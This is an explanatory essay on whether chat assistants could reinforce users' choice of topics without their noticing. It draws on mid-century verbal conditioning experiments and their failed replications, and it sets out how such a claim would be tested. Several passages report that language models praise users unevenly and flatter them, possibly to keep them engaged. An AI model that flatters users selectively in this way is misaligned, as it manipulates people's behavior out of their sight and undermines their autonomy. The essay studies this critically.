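# Unnoticed reinforcement of users by conversational AI

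## What unnoticed reinforcement is and how it would show itself

Reinforcement happens when a consequence that follows a behavior makes that behavior more frequent. The classic example is a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but for people the consequence can be as slight as a nod or a word of praise. EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning* recounts how, in the 1950s, Joel Greenspoon got people to say more plural nouns by having an examiner murmur "mmm-hmm" after each one. Psychologists have disagreed since then about whether people can change what they say under rewards like these without noticing the connection. Chat systems make the question relevant again because they answer every message, often with praise.

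Suppose a woman uses a chat assistant most evenings. Usually she wants a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, and the assistant supplies it without comment. Sometimes she writes what she thinks about a moral problem at work, and the reply tends to open by calling her view thoughtful. Two months later she writes about moral problems far more often than before. If a friend asked why, she would say work has been difficult, and that may be the whole explanation. But the praise may also have contributed, and she would have no easy way to tell.

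Language models do praise users this unevenly. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models praise a user more than the user's contribution and likely ability warrant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning and 1.3% of its replies on economics. The "users" were personas written by the researchers, so these figures describe the models' behavior and not the effect of such praise on people.

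### The vocabulary of reinforcement

Whether something is a reinforcer depends on its effect on behavior, not on how pleasant or unpleasant it seems. The psychologist B. F. Skinner described a direct test in chapter 5 of *Science and Human Behavior*: count how often a response occurs, make some event depend on that response, and see whether the count changes. This can sound circular, since the event counts as a reinforcer because it reinforces. Skinner replied that sorting events by their measured effects is empirical, and that the reasoning is circular only if someone then explains the effect by saying that the event is a reinforcer. So the claim that praise reinforces the woman in the example is a guess until somebody has counted her messages. A longer answer, a follow-up question, or the disappearance of a warning she found tiresome might work just as well.

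Verplanck's *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* describes how students in a laboratory course conditioned one another. The experimenter told the subject only to earn points, one for every tap of a pencil on the table, and then tapped the pencil whenever the subject touched a forefinger to the chin. Touching the chin was the response class, the kind of act that earns the reward. In other runs the class was verbal, such as any mention of a member of the subject's family. Before starting, the experimenter counted how often the subject already performed the act, which gave the baseline. For acts too rare to wait for, such as taking the top off a fountain pen and putting it back on, the experimenter used shaping, giving a point first for any movement at all, then only for movements of the right hand, then only for touching the pen, and so on in small steps.

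After a hundred rewards in a row, the experimenter changed the reward schedule, the rule that determines which behavior earns a reward and when. Some subjects earned a point only for the first chin-tap after each thirty-second interval, others only after a set number of taps. Finally, the experimenter stopped giving points and recorded extinction, the decline of a behavior after its reinforcement stops, until the subject tapped their chin no more than twice in three minutes.

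In the chat, the response class is messages in which the woman sets out a moral view, here called target messages. The baseline is how often she sent them before the praise began. Shaping would occur if the assistant at first praised any opinion and later only the more sweeping ones. The schedule is irregular, which matters when looking for extinction because behavior rewarded only occasionally usually takes longer to die out than behavior rewarded every time.

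### Contingency

A reward can select one kind of message only if it depends on the kind of message. Contingency is the measure of that dependence:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{approval} \mid \text{target message}) - P(\text{approval} \mid \text{other message})$$

The first term is the chance of approval after a target message, and the second is the chance after any other message. Laboratory studies of action and reward, such as *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing*, use the same difference, with "no action" in place of "other message". A positive ΔP means that the behavior makes the reward more likely, and a negative ΔP means less likely. ΔP is zero when the two chances are equal, however often the reward comes.

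Take two chat systems, each of which receives 40 target messages and 60 others.

| | Praise after target messages | Praise after other messages | Praise in total | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 75 of 100 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| System B | 30 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 36 of 100 | 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 |

Only System B selectively rewards target messages, although System A gives about twice as much praise and might well seem more worrying to someone reading its replies. System A treats a user the same way whatever she writes about. This is noncontingent approval, and *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (Compton and Nagendran, 2026) argues that current chatbots lean toward it.

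System B would become like System A if it praised 39 more of the 60 other messages, because its ΔP would drop to zero even though target messages received as much praise as before. Experimenters call this contingency degradation. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, for example, people first learned to act for a reward, and then the researchers added rewards that didn't require the action. Someone whose behavior follows the contingency should then act less, even though the action still brings as much reward as before.

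A ΔP of zero makes selective reinforcement unlikely but doesn't quite rule it out, because System A's praise still arrives right after each target message, and closeness in time could be enough to strengthen the behavior. Skinner believed something like this in 1948, when he described pigeons that developed odd rituals while food arrived on a timer. Later work gives the idea little support. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviews experiments in which pigeons first learned to peck for food and then got food at similar intervals whether they pecked or not. In many of these the pecking fell, often to almost nothing. The evidence from people is also thin. Ono gave 20 students three levers and rewards that didn't depend on what they did, and only three students developed consistent "superstitious" habits.

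Users also see only a sample of the contingency. *Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency* describes a participant who responds on 18 of 20 opportunities and so learns very little about what happens without a response. Similarly, if a user sends System B 18 target messages and two others, there is an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that neither of the two others draws praise, and those two replies are her only experience of the alternative. If the praise works, she sends fewer and fewer of the messages that System B tends to leave without praise, so she sees less and less of the evidence that would reveal its effect.

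### Four things a person can fail to notice

"Without noticing" is ambiguous because there are four things a chat user might not notice: the reward, that it depends on what she writes, that her writing has changed, and that someone or something arranged this. Verplanck defined awareness as being able to state a rule that the experimenter is following, and pointed out that a subject may know one such rule and miss the others.

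Psychologists can hide a reward, or a cue to it, by flashing it too briefly to see. In a chat, praise appears on the screen in plain words, and a user who skims past it can scroll back to it later. Stimulus awareness, the conscious perception of the cue or reward, is therefore rarely in doubt, so whether reinforcement goes unnoticed depends mainly on the other three kinds of noticing.

Contingency awareness means recognizing that a reward depends on one's own behavior. A user of System B might notice every compliment and still lack this awareness, believing that the assistant compliments everybody about everything. Verplanck reported that about half of the subjects in the motor experiments did not work out what earned them points until long after their rate of responding had settled.

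The change in behavior can also escape notice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions, under conditions that tend to shift those opinions. They then asked the writers what they had thought a week earlier. The writers' views had moved substantially, but they reported having held their present view all along, while a control group remembered its old opinions accurately. It is harder still for a chat user to notice that her habits have drifted over two months, unless she goes back and counts.

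One of Verplanck's subjects, who was earning points for words that referred to family members, broke off and said, "You've got me talking about my family, and it's none of your business." That subject had noticed the change and knew who was responsible, but may not have worked out the rule. Some chat users are in a similar position. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects comments from people who recognize ChatGPT's flattery and attribute it to how OpenAI trained the model, or to a business decision to keep them engaged. People can know that a system flatters without knowing which of their own messages it flatters. Uneven praise could also come out of training without anyone having chosen it.

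A user can choose consciously without noticing the reinforcement that shaped the choice. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks are skeptical that unconscious factors do much in human decisions. They argue this partly by distinguishing proximal causes, which operate at the moment of choice, from distal causes, which come earlier. Someone may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, having long forgotten that her mother told her so. Newell and Shanks think it wrong to call that an unconscious decision, and they seem right. By the same reasoning, the woman who writes about moral problems because she finds them absorbing gives a true account of her choice, even if she finds them absorbing because of two months of compliments. A study showing that users choose consciously would therefore not rule out unnoticed reinforcement.

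### Effects that look like reinforcement

People adopt the words of whoever they are talking to, which is called lexical alignment. It needs no reward. If the assistant keeps writing "integrity", a user may start writing it too, simply from having read it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) observes that users learn which phrasings get useful responses and also accommodate to a chatbot's conversational style. The first is reinforcement, though probably of a kind that users notice, and the second may be only alignment. To distinguish reinforcement from alignment, an experimenter would have to hold the assistant's vocabulary constant and vary only what it approves of.

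Arguments also change people, by giving them reasons. In the "reinforcing" condition of the experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), the bot declared complete agreement with whatever opinion the participant had expressed, then added an argument for it. If participants came away more convinced, either the agreement or the argument could have been the cause. Praise without an argument gives no reason to believe anything. Whether its influence counts as manipulation is a separate question. According to *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), the answer depends on transparency, the user's autonomy and the mechanism of influence, as well as on the information given.

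Heavier use of a product is easier to confuse with the effect at issue because it may also be reinforcement, but of a different response class. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) interprets compulsive chatbot use as reinforcement and lists agreeable responses among the design features that contribute to it. In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than twice as long after a message from either side that expressed romantic interest as after one that did not. That is a correlation with how much people write, and it doesn't show what they write about. Someone who writes nothing gets no praise, so for the act of writing at all, ΔP is 0.75 with System A in the table and 0.36 with System B. If praise works on this user, System A is more likely to keep her writing, while System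 B is more likely to change her subject.

The word "reinforcement" also appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat models, but there the reward is used to train the model and isn't given to the user. As Compton and Nagendran describe it, raters choose which of several responses is more helpful, polite or empathetic, a second model learns to predict their choices, and fine-tuning then adjusts the chat model's parameters to favor responses that score well. This may well affect what the model later praises.

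### What a claim has to show

Skinner's direct test is a start, but a behavior can become more frequent for many reasons. A convincing claim that a chat system has reinforced its users' behavior without their noticing would have to pass five tests.

1. The consequence was contingent. This means counting the replies to both kinds of message, in the conversations that the users actually had, and finding a ΔP clearly above zero. A tally of praise after target messages alone cannot distinguish System A from System B.

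2. The behavior rose over its baseline. The share of target messages is the safer measure, since a user who goes from 40 in 100 to 80 in 200 has doubled the count and changed only how much she writes.

3. The behavior fell or reversed when the contingency changed. The researcher can stop the praise, spread it evenly over all messages, or move it to a different kind of message. *Placebo Groups in Research on the Effectiveness of ABA Therapeutic Techniques* describes the standard design, in which each person serves as their own control while the researcher introduces a condition and withdraws it. Moving the praise is the most telling version, because extinction can be slow after irregular rewards, whereas a reversal also predicts a rise somewhere else.

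4. Mere exposure to the praise did not produce the rise. The usual safeguard is a yoked control, a partner who receives the same rewards at the same moments regardless of their own behavior. *Neuronal population activity dynamics reveal a low-dimensional signature of operant learning* did this with nerve preparations from sea slugs: the activity pattern that triggered the reward increased more in the contingent preparations than in their yoked partners, and other patterns did not differ. A yoked chat user would get her partner's compliments at her partner's moments, so the wording would have to be general enough to fit any message.

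5. A sound test found no awareness. Newell and Shanks set four criteria. The answers should be reliable, so that embarrassment about fishing for compliments, say, does not distort them. The questions should be relevant to what actually drove the behavior: a user who has worked out that "it likes it when I get personal" has noticed something useful, and a question about moral topics alone would miss it. They should come during the behavior or immediately after it. And they should be sensitive, which in a chat would mean asking with the conversation still in view.

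The awareness test needs a comparison group too. *The impact of influences in a medical screening programme invitation* reports a trial in which people read one of seven pamphlets, six of them written to steer the reader's choice and one neutral. Between 22% and 40% of the readers of those six said that the pamphlet was meant to direct them, but so did 28% of the people who read the neutral one. When the researchers asked readers to point to the influence, 4% to 29% found it, depending on the pamphlet. A chat study would have to put its awareness questions to the yoked users as well, since some of them will report a pattern in praise that had none.

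## Experiments that rewarded what people said in conversation

During much of the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tested whether a listener's approval changes what a speaker says, and by 1967 they had published several hundred experiments. Kennedy (1967) reviewed this literature for a doctoral dissertation, *A comparison of the reinforcing value of five stimuli conditions*, and noted that most of the experiments had positive results. But the best-known experiment on ordinary conversation, the setting closest to a chat with an AI, held up poorly when other psychologists tried to repeat it.

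### Plural nouns, pronouns and attitudes

Greenspoon's 1955 experiment with plural nouns set the pattern for later experiments. People said single words, and the experimenter responded to some of them with "mmm-hmm" or "huh-uh". Greenspoon tested each sound on plural nouns and on all other words. According to Kennedy's summary, "mmm-hmm" increased both classes, while "huh-uh" reduced plural nouns but increased the other words. So "huh-uh", which most people hear as disapproval, reinforced one of the two classes, which is a good reason to identify reinforcers by their effects. People who used a lot of plurals from the start didn't increase them much, perhaps because they had less room to.

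Rewards can also strengthen a narrower class of speech than the experimenter has in mind. In continuous speech, rewarding plural nouns strengthened certain plurals, those ending in an *s* or *z* sound. Researchers who look for reinforcement in chats have the same problem. They might count messages about morality when the assistant's praise has been strengthening messages in which the user confesses to something.

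Many later experimenters used a more structured task, named after the psychologist Taffel. The participant gets a card with a verb and six pronouns, and makes up a sentence that uses the verb and starts with one of the pronouns. After some unrewarded trials, the experimenter starts saying "good" whenever the sentence begins with "I" or "we". The task is easy to score, and the participant chooses from the same six pronouns on every trial.

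The better experiments also had a group that got no reward, since people's word choices may drift as they get used to a task. Meyer and Crum (1966), in *Verbal conditioning with “positive” and “positive and negative” reinforcement*, randomly assigned 30 students to three groups of ten. The experimenters wanted the students to say more nouns for living things. One group got no reaction, one heard "mm-hmm" after those nouns, and one heard "mm-hmm" after those nouns and "huh-uh" after other nouns. The combination worked better than "mm-hmm" alone. This makes sense, because someone who hears both sounds gets information about every noun, while someone who hears only "mm-hmm" has to work out what silence means.

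Some experimenters tried to influence what people said about things they care about, rather than trivial features of speech such as plural nouns. Kennedy's review includes an experiment by Hildum and Brown in which an interviewer got people to express more favorable attitudes to an educational philosophy by saying "good", and one by Ekman that changed the attitudes people expressed to capital punishment. Sullivan and Calvin tried to change opinions in this way and failed.

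The results also conflict on which kinds of approval work. In Hildum and Brown's interviews, "good" had an effect but "mm-hmm" did not. Daily used both to reinforce the pronouns "I" and "we", and neither had an effect. Merbaum got people to make more emotional statements about themselves by restating what they had just said, but found no significant effect of "mm-hmm" or "good". Adams and Frye, in a similar interview, found that restatement made people talk about themselves less and "mm-hmm" made them talk about themselves more. The setting may determine what comes across as approval, or some of these results may be noise. Either way, I would not put much weight on any one of them.

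It is also unclear how far such changes carry over to other situations. Ryan and Krumboltz reinforced students in counseling sessions for deliberating and for making decisions, and found signs that the students also did more of this when they worked on a problem in a classroom. But two groups of researchers used approval to get patients with schizophrenia to give common answers more often in word-association tests, and neither found a significant change outside the test. Similarly, a chat user who is reinforced for writing about moral problems to an assistant might not think more about them at work.

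### An experiment among friends

*The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (Verplanck, 1955) describes an attempt to produce the effect in everyday conversation. Seventeen students from a course on the psychology of learning, most of them Harvard undergraduates, started conversations with 24 people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Most were the students' friends or roommates, but they also included a date, an uncle and one stranger. Most of the conversations took place in student rooms, though one was in a hospital ward and another was over the telephone. The topics included Marxism, vacations, the theory of music and Liberace.

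The response class was statements of opinion. To keep the scoring simple, the students counted a statement as an opinion only if it began with a phrase like "I think", "I believe" or "It seems to me". They made one kind of mark for opinions and another for everything else the speaker said, keeping the tally minute by minute and disguising it as doodles or marks in the margin of a book.

Each conversation had three ten-minute periods. For 17 of the speakers, the first period was the baseline. The student said almost nothing, and asked "What did you say?" if the speaker began to run out of things to say. In the second period the student responded to every opinion, agreeing with some speakers ("You're right", or a nod and a smile) and paraphrasing what others said. In the third period the student either stopped responding or disagreed with every opinion.

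The other seven speakers got agreement first, then silence, then agreement again. They gave opinions less often in the middle period, while everyone else gave them more often. Both groups should have shown a rise if opinions simply became more common as a conversation warmed up.

| Median share of statements that were opinions | First 10 minutes | Second 10 minutes | Third 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
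| 17 speakers | 0.32 (no response) | 0.56 (agreement or paraphrase) | 0.33 (silence or disagreement) |
| 7 speakers | 0.57 (agreement) | 0.30 (silence) | 0.60 (agreement) |

For all 24 speakers, opinions made up a larger share of statements when the student reinforced them than during the unreinforced baseline period. For 21 speakers, the share fell once the reinforcement stopped. Verplanck found no significant change in the number of statements per minute in either group. In the larger group, the median was 5.3 at baseline, 5.7 during reinforcement and 5.2 afterwards.

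Paraphrase worked about as well as agreement on average, but its effect varied much more between speakers. One speaker's share of opinions rose by only 5% under paraphrase, while another's rose more than elevenfold, which is possible only for someone who gave hardly any opinions to begin with. If paraphrase is a reinforcer, a chat assistant could reinforce a user just by restating her point before answering it. Counting compliments would not detect this, because the assistant need not praise her at all.

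These effects are large, and they rise and fall with the treatment, as effects of reinforcement should. If each speaker had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all 24 going up would be one in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, though it was never the main concern.

The students knew what was supposed to happen, and they scored the conversations by hand while taking part in them. Only one had a tape recorder. We know that their standards differed because when the same student reported on two speakers, the speakers' rates of talking were correlated at 0.65. Unless fast talkers have fast-talking friends, much of this must come from the students' own habits, including what they counted as a statement. Each speaker is compared with his or her own baseline, so differences between students wouldn't produce the effect by themselves, but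 it would appear if a student's standard shifted between periods. The students probably listened harder during reinforcement, when they had to catch every "I think" immediately in order to agree with it, than during the baseline, when missing an opinion had no consequence.

Verplanck considered two explanations of this kind. He doubted that suggestion had much influenced the scoring, partly because some students were openly skeptical about the experiment before they saw the results. He also wrote that the possibility that students had made up data "can be rejected without hesitation", citing their earlier work and the consistency of the results. Neither reason is very reassuring. Students who invented data and knew what it should look like would also be expected to produce consistent results.

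Even with perfect scoring, the baseline period would have been a problem, because the speakers were talking to a friend who barely reacted to anything. Someone in that odd position may well stick to safe topics like a vacation. When the friend starts reacting again, the speaker may offer more opinions because the conversation feels normal, and not because the friend's agreement depends on hearing opinions. In the terms of the previous section, Verplanck changed both the contingency and the total amount of approval. To separate the two, he would have needed yoked controls, whose friends agreed just as often, regardless of what the speakers said.

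Kennedy's own experiment, with students in a mock counseling session, came closer to this. The interviewers tried to increase the students' statements about themselves by responding with "mm-hmm", "good", "I see" or a short paraphrase. They also used the same response at random moments during the baseline and extinction periods. The student therefore never faced a silent listener, and the main change between periods was whether the response depended on what the student said. A chat experiment could easily copy this design and probably should.

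### Attempts to repeat it

Verplanck had already seen that such effects could be unreliable. *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* recounts that students in one of his introductory laboratory classes tried to reproduce Greenspoon's result with plural nouns. A few succeeded with some of their subjects, but most failed with every subject. The successful students seemed to be the better-looking, more mature and more popular ones. This was a casual impression, but it led Verplanck to suspect that approval works only on people who care about it or at least react to it in some way.

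Verplanck therefore turned to the points procedure described in the previous section, which forces subjects to react to each point they earn by having them write it down. Failures became much less common. But the procedure makes the experiment less relevant to ordinary talk, where nobody hands out points, and Verplanck warned that many people will not become conditioned when the instructions don't require them to respond to the reward. Something similar probably applies to chats with AI, since praise at the top of a reply can hardly reinforce anything in a user who skips straight to the answer.

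The opinion experiment fared worse when Azrin, Holz, Ulrich and Goldiamond tried to repeat it, in several attempts published in 1961. In the first, which Kennedy describes as a faithful replication, only two of the 19 student experimenters followed the procedure, and there was evidence that some had invented part or all of their data. Four experienced experimenters then tried, and none could complete the experiment. When the experimenters didn't react to what the speakers said, all 12 speakers walked out within ten minutes.

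This is hard to reconcile with what Verplanck's students reported. Seventeen of their speakers reportedly talked for about ten minutes to someone who hardly responded. The students could ask an occasional "What did you say?" to keep them going, but said they rarely needed to. Later in the conversations, seven of the 24 speakers left or fell silent before the ten minutes of silence or disagreement were over, so Verplanck's students did run into the problem, but far less often. Perhaps friends are more patient, and the occasional question may have helped. Some of the students may also have improvised more than they admitted.

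Ulrich tried the experiment again in 1962, with 151 student experimenters. Only about one in five managed to follow the procedure and still finish the conversation. In the completed sessions, people did not give opinions significantly more often under reinforcement or significantly less often afterwards.

These failures don't all count against Verplanck in the same way. If an experimenter can't sit through ten minutes of near silence without breaking the rules, that shows the procedure is hard to carry out, but not whether agreement encourages opinions. Other students invented the data in 1961, so this doesn't prove that Verplanck's students did the same. It does show that a class given this task may hand in made-up results, which Verplanck had ruled out. Ulrich's result is the most direct evidence against the effect, because the experimenters followed the procedure and the effect still didn't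 appear. However, only about 30 of the original 151 experimenters finished, and they may have been unusual.

I don't think we should use Verplanck's figures to estimate how strongly agreement affects speech. Verplanck reported that the typical speaker's share of opinions nearly doubled within ten minutes and that every speaker's share rose at least a little. Given the later attempts, those results are too large and consistent to believe. The effect may well exist, though, since it turned up repeatedly in more structured tasks.

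Other researchers who used interviews often had to ask questions to keep people talking. Strong reviewed several attempts to control conversation and concluded that verbal conditioning works only if people get instructions beforehand or have something recurring to respond to, such as a standard test item or the experimenter's own contributions. A chat with an AI system meets the second condition because the system replies to every message. A program can also give approval according to a fixed rule indefinitely, which the student experimenters found difficult.

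### Who gives the approval, and how

Experiments by Robert Rosenthal, a psychologist at Harvard, had shown that researchers tend to get the results they expect. But researchers usually also want those results, so it wasn't clear whether the expectation or the desire mattered. In *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research*, Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues (1966) separated the two in an experiment on verbal conditioning.

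The experimenters were 19 male graduate students in engineering and applied physics, and the subjects were 60 women from a secretarial school in Boston. Each woman made up 80 sentences in a version of the Taffel task. The first 20 served as a baseline. During the other 60, the experimenter said "good" whenever she used "I" or "we". She wrote each sentence down before reading it aloud, so the experimenter had little chance to mishear or miscount.

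Just before starting, each experimenter found a note on his desk. Half of the notes predicted that his subjects would condition well, and half that they would condition poorly. Some notes described people who condition easily as quick learners, while others described them as "putty in the hands of advertisers and salesmen". The experimenters believed that their subjects had been matched to them in personality, so each note was in effect a comment on the experimenter too.

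The figures below are the average increase in "I" and "we" sentences, out of 20, from the first block of sentences to the last.

| | Told to expect conditioning | Told not to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Told that it is a sign of learning ability | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Told that it is a sign of being easily manipulated | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Experimenters who both expected and wanted conditioning got it, but so did those who neither expected nor wanted it. In these two groups, every experimenter's subjects increased their use of "I" and "we" on average. The same was true for 56% of the experimenters in the other two groups. Expecting conditioning made no difference by itself, and neither did wanting it.

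This surprised Rosenthal and colleagues, who tentatively suggested that the experimenters in the other groups had said "good" with less conviction because the note had insulted them. It implied that they were slow or easily led, whereas experimenters in the two successful groups had read that they were clever or had minds of their own. Subjects did rate the insulted experimenters' voices as less expressive, and subjects who rated their experimenter's voice as more expressive tended to condition more. Both relationships are weak, though (p = .08 in each case), and the subjects filled in 28 rating scales, so a few results of this size would turn up by chance.

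The explanation may be wrong, but the experiment is still relevant to the earlier ones. It doesn't support the simple idea that experimenters find conditioning because they expect to. But the same word, following the same rule, produced an increase of about three sentences in some groups and about one in others. The subjects wrote their sentences down, so this difference probably reflects what they did rather than how the experimenters scored it. Every group heard "good", so we can't tell how much of even the larger increase was due to the reward. Still, the reinforcer in these experiments seems to have included both the word and the manner of the person who said it, which nobody controlled.

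The right manner may be interested and businesslike, since the subjects who conditioned most tended to describe their experimenters that way (both correlations were 0.43). But Rosenthal and colleagues pointed out that the effect could run the other way, with people thinking better of someone who has influenced them. A text-based assistant has no tone of voice, and its praise doesn't depend on whether someone insulted it earlier that day. But these experiments can't show whether its users see it as interested in them.

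### Taking the judgment out of the scoring

Several later designs relied less on the experimenter's judgment. Levin (1961), in *The operant conditioning of a social response*, treated the order in which group members speak as the response to be reinforced. Recording who spoke after whom takes much less judgment than deciding whether a remark is an opinion. Levin also assumed that the laws of learning found in individual animals would explain this group behavior without a special theory of groups. If so, reinforcement could shape a pattern that no single person produces.

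Another method is to separate the speaker from the listener. In one experiment, four adults each talked to an experimenter in another room who could reply only with a short beep. They had to find a topic the experimenter had in mind, and they knew that a beep meant they were on it or getting close. In the second session, the experimenter couldn't hear them, and the beeps came at about the same rate and spacing as before. In the third session, the beeps were meaningful again, but the target was a new topic. Transcripts of the recordings let researchers follow the talk step by step.

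This design addresses several of the problems in Verplanck's experiment. A beep has no tone of voice, a recording can be checked, and the middle session keeps the amount of reward roughly constant while removing its link to what participants said. Its weakness as evidence about unnoticed reinforcement is that the instructions told participants what the beeps meant, so they knew they were playing a game of hot and cold.

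More recent work has looked at whom people talk to, rather than what they say. In 1974 Conger and Killeen published a widely cited demonstration of "matching" in conversation. In animal experiments, matching means that when two options are each rewarded from time to time, an animal divides its behavior between them roughly in proportion to the rewards it gets from each. In conversation, someone with two partners, one of whom gives three quarters of the approval, should direct about three quarters of their talk to that partner.

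In *Allocation of Speech in Conversation*, Simon and Baum (2017) had nine German speakers each take part in two 90-minute sessions with two conversation partners who were working for the experimenters. Each partner gave approval on a separate variable-interval schedule, meaning that approval became due after unpredictable lengths of time. In one session a partner gave approval only when the participant was making eye contact, and in the other a partner gave it regardless of where the participant was looking. FORRT's *Use of Concurrent Operants in Small Group Research*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the study as a failed replication because participants' behavior showed no systematic relation to each partner's share of the approval.

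The sample was only nine people, and dividing attention between two partners is different from changing the subject with one. But the sessions were three times as long as Verplanck's conversations, and the partners had instructions about when to give approval. If approval influenced ordinary talk as strongly as Verplanck described, we would expect to see some effect here.

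## Tests of whether the speakers were aware

In experiments where approval changed what people said, participants may have worked out what the experimenter wanted and complied. Most psychologists who ran such experiments in the 1950s thought they had ruled this out by questioning participants afterwards. In the 1960s, critics asked more questions and found many more participants who had noticed something. Much of the disagreement about unnoticed reinforcement is about how to question participants.

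### Short interviews

*The Effects of Degree of Structure of Paradigm and Reinforcement on Awareness* (Maxwell, 1970) describes how early experimenters checked whether speakers were aware. Greenspoon asked four questions after the extinction trials and discarded the data from ten of the 75 students because they had connected the sound with their own words. Taffel briefly interviewed 90 hospital patients and judged none of them aware. Krasner surveyed 31 experiments and found that more than half reported no aware participants.

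In these reports "aware" usually meant able to state the experimenter's rule, which is a demanding standard. Mandler and Kaplan, who also tried to reinforce plural nouns with "mmm-hmm", at first found almost no effect. They then asked participants what the sound had meant to them. Those who took it to mean they were on the right track had said more plural nouns, and those who took it to mean they had made a mistake had said fewer. Nobody could state the rule, so none of them counted as aware by the usual standard. Yet the effect of the sound depended on what people thought it meant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reward strengthens a habit automatically.

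*Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* reports two more of Verplanck's class experiments, in which student experimenters asked fellow students to say words and, after the first hundred, began reacting to certain kinds of words. In one experiment they said "mmm-hmm" or "good" or conspicuously made a note on the data sheet, and in the other they said only "mmm-hmm" or "good". At the end they asked the speakers a single open question, which was to tell all they could about the experiment.

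| Rewarded words | Speakers who said more of them | Mentioned the reaction | Named the class exactly | Named it at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 13 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Travel or living things | 14 of 16 | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

For the travel and living-things words, 20% of speakers count as aware if they must give the exact rule, 53% if part of it is enough, and 87% if they only need to have noticed the reaction. Someone who was earning approval for travel words might say that the experimenter liked "geographic locations". One speaker explained, "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them." That person followed a rule on purpose but would count as unaware by the strictest standard.

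An open question doesn't reveal the reinforcement to participants, but they have to guess what is worth mentioning. Someone who noticed the murmuring but took it for a mannerism may not bring it up.

### Rules that are only partly right

The psychologist Don Dulany based an objection to the whole literature on near misses like "geographic locations". According to *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* (Dixon, 1966), Dulany repeated Greenspoon's experiment in 1961 and found nobody who could say that plural nouns earned the sound. But 34 participants thought the experiment was about their associations, and 11 of them thought the sound rewarded staying in the same category of words. Those 11 showed strong conditioning. People who only thought the experiment was about associations showed moderate conditioning, and people with no hypothesis did no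 better than a control group.

Dulany used the term "correlated hypothesis" for a rule that is wrong but earns the reward anyway. Suppose the experimenter says "mmm-hmm" after plural nouns, and a student who hears it after saying "apples" decides to keep naming fruit. The student's next words are likely to be "pears" and "plums", which are also plural.

Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Say that within a category, a word matches the one before it (both singular or both plural) 90% of the time, and that the first word of a new category is plural 20% of the time. A student who ignores the sound, and stays or moves on equally often, will in the long run say plural nouns 25% of the time. If the student instead stays after every "mmm-hmm" and moves on after every silence, the long-run share of plurals, *p*, satisfies

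$$p = 0.9p + 0.2(1 - p)$$

which gives *p* = 2/3. The share of plural nouns has gone from a quarter to two thirds, and the student has never thought about plurals.

An interviewer who asks only about plural nouns will record a student as conditioned without awareness, even if the student was aware of whatever else was guiding their answers. Newell and Shanks try to prevent this by requiring that questions be relevant to what drove the behavior.

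Greenspoon answered in 1963 that a person's own words can cue the next ones, so that "apples" brings up "pears" without any decision to stay with fruit. On this view, people form their hypothesis after the conditioning, when the interviewer asks what was going on and they look back over what they said and describe the pattern. An interview at the end of the session cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that the people who can describe a pattern are the ones whose speech changed.

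### Longer interviews

Saul Levin (not the Levin who studied the order of speaking in groups) worked under Charles Spielberger, who became one of the main critics. In 1961 Levin used both a short interview and a longer, more sensitive one. Some people seemed unaware in the short interview but turned out to be aware in the longer one, and these people had been conditioned. When the interview was long enough, Spielberger found conditioning only in people who were aware. Spielberger and DeNike also reported in 1962 that their attempt to replicate Greenspoon's plural-noun experiment had failed.

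In 1962 Dulany published a more elaborate scheme, which grades three kinds of report. A reinforcement hypothesis is a belief about what the reward signifies, a behavioral hypothesis is a belief about what one is supposed to say, and a behavioral intention is what one was trying to say. Their correlations with performance were 0.36, 0.57 and 0.71. The squares of these correlations show that reinforcement hypotheses account for about 13% of the variation in performance between people, and intentions for about 50%. Dulany had predicted this order, on the theory that rewards affect what people say only through what they intend to say.

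Dixon's version of the interview shows why the order of the questions matters. Participants were first asked whether they had noticed the experimenter saying anything, and then whether it seemed random or followed something they did. Next they were asked about the purpose of the "good", which revealed to anyone who had missed it that the experimenter had been saying "good". The fourth question was whether there was something they were supposed to say. The interview then turned to how they had chosen their words. Dixon had people write their answers in order and forbade them to revise earlier ones, so hints in later questions could not affect those answers. Reports of intentions had correlated best with performance in Dulany's experiment, but Dixon's question about intentions came after all the hints, so some people may have worked out the rule during the interview.

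Long interviews also miss people who do know the rule. In *The relationship between awareness and verbal conditioning*, Richman, Riddle and colleagues (1970) gave 80 students the Taffel task, in which "good" follows sentences that begin with "I" or "we". Outside the room, each student met someone who pretended to be waiting for a second part of the experiment. This person let slip to half of the students that the experimenter seemed to want "I" and "we", and warned them not to say where they had heard it. These students used the two pronouns more even before any reward, so they had evidently understood the tip. Yet 11 of these 40 students did not report the rule when interviewed afterwards, compared with 14 of the 40 who had no tip.

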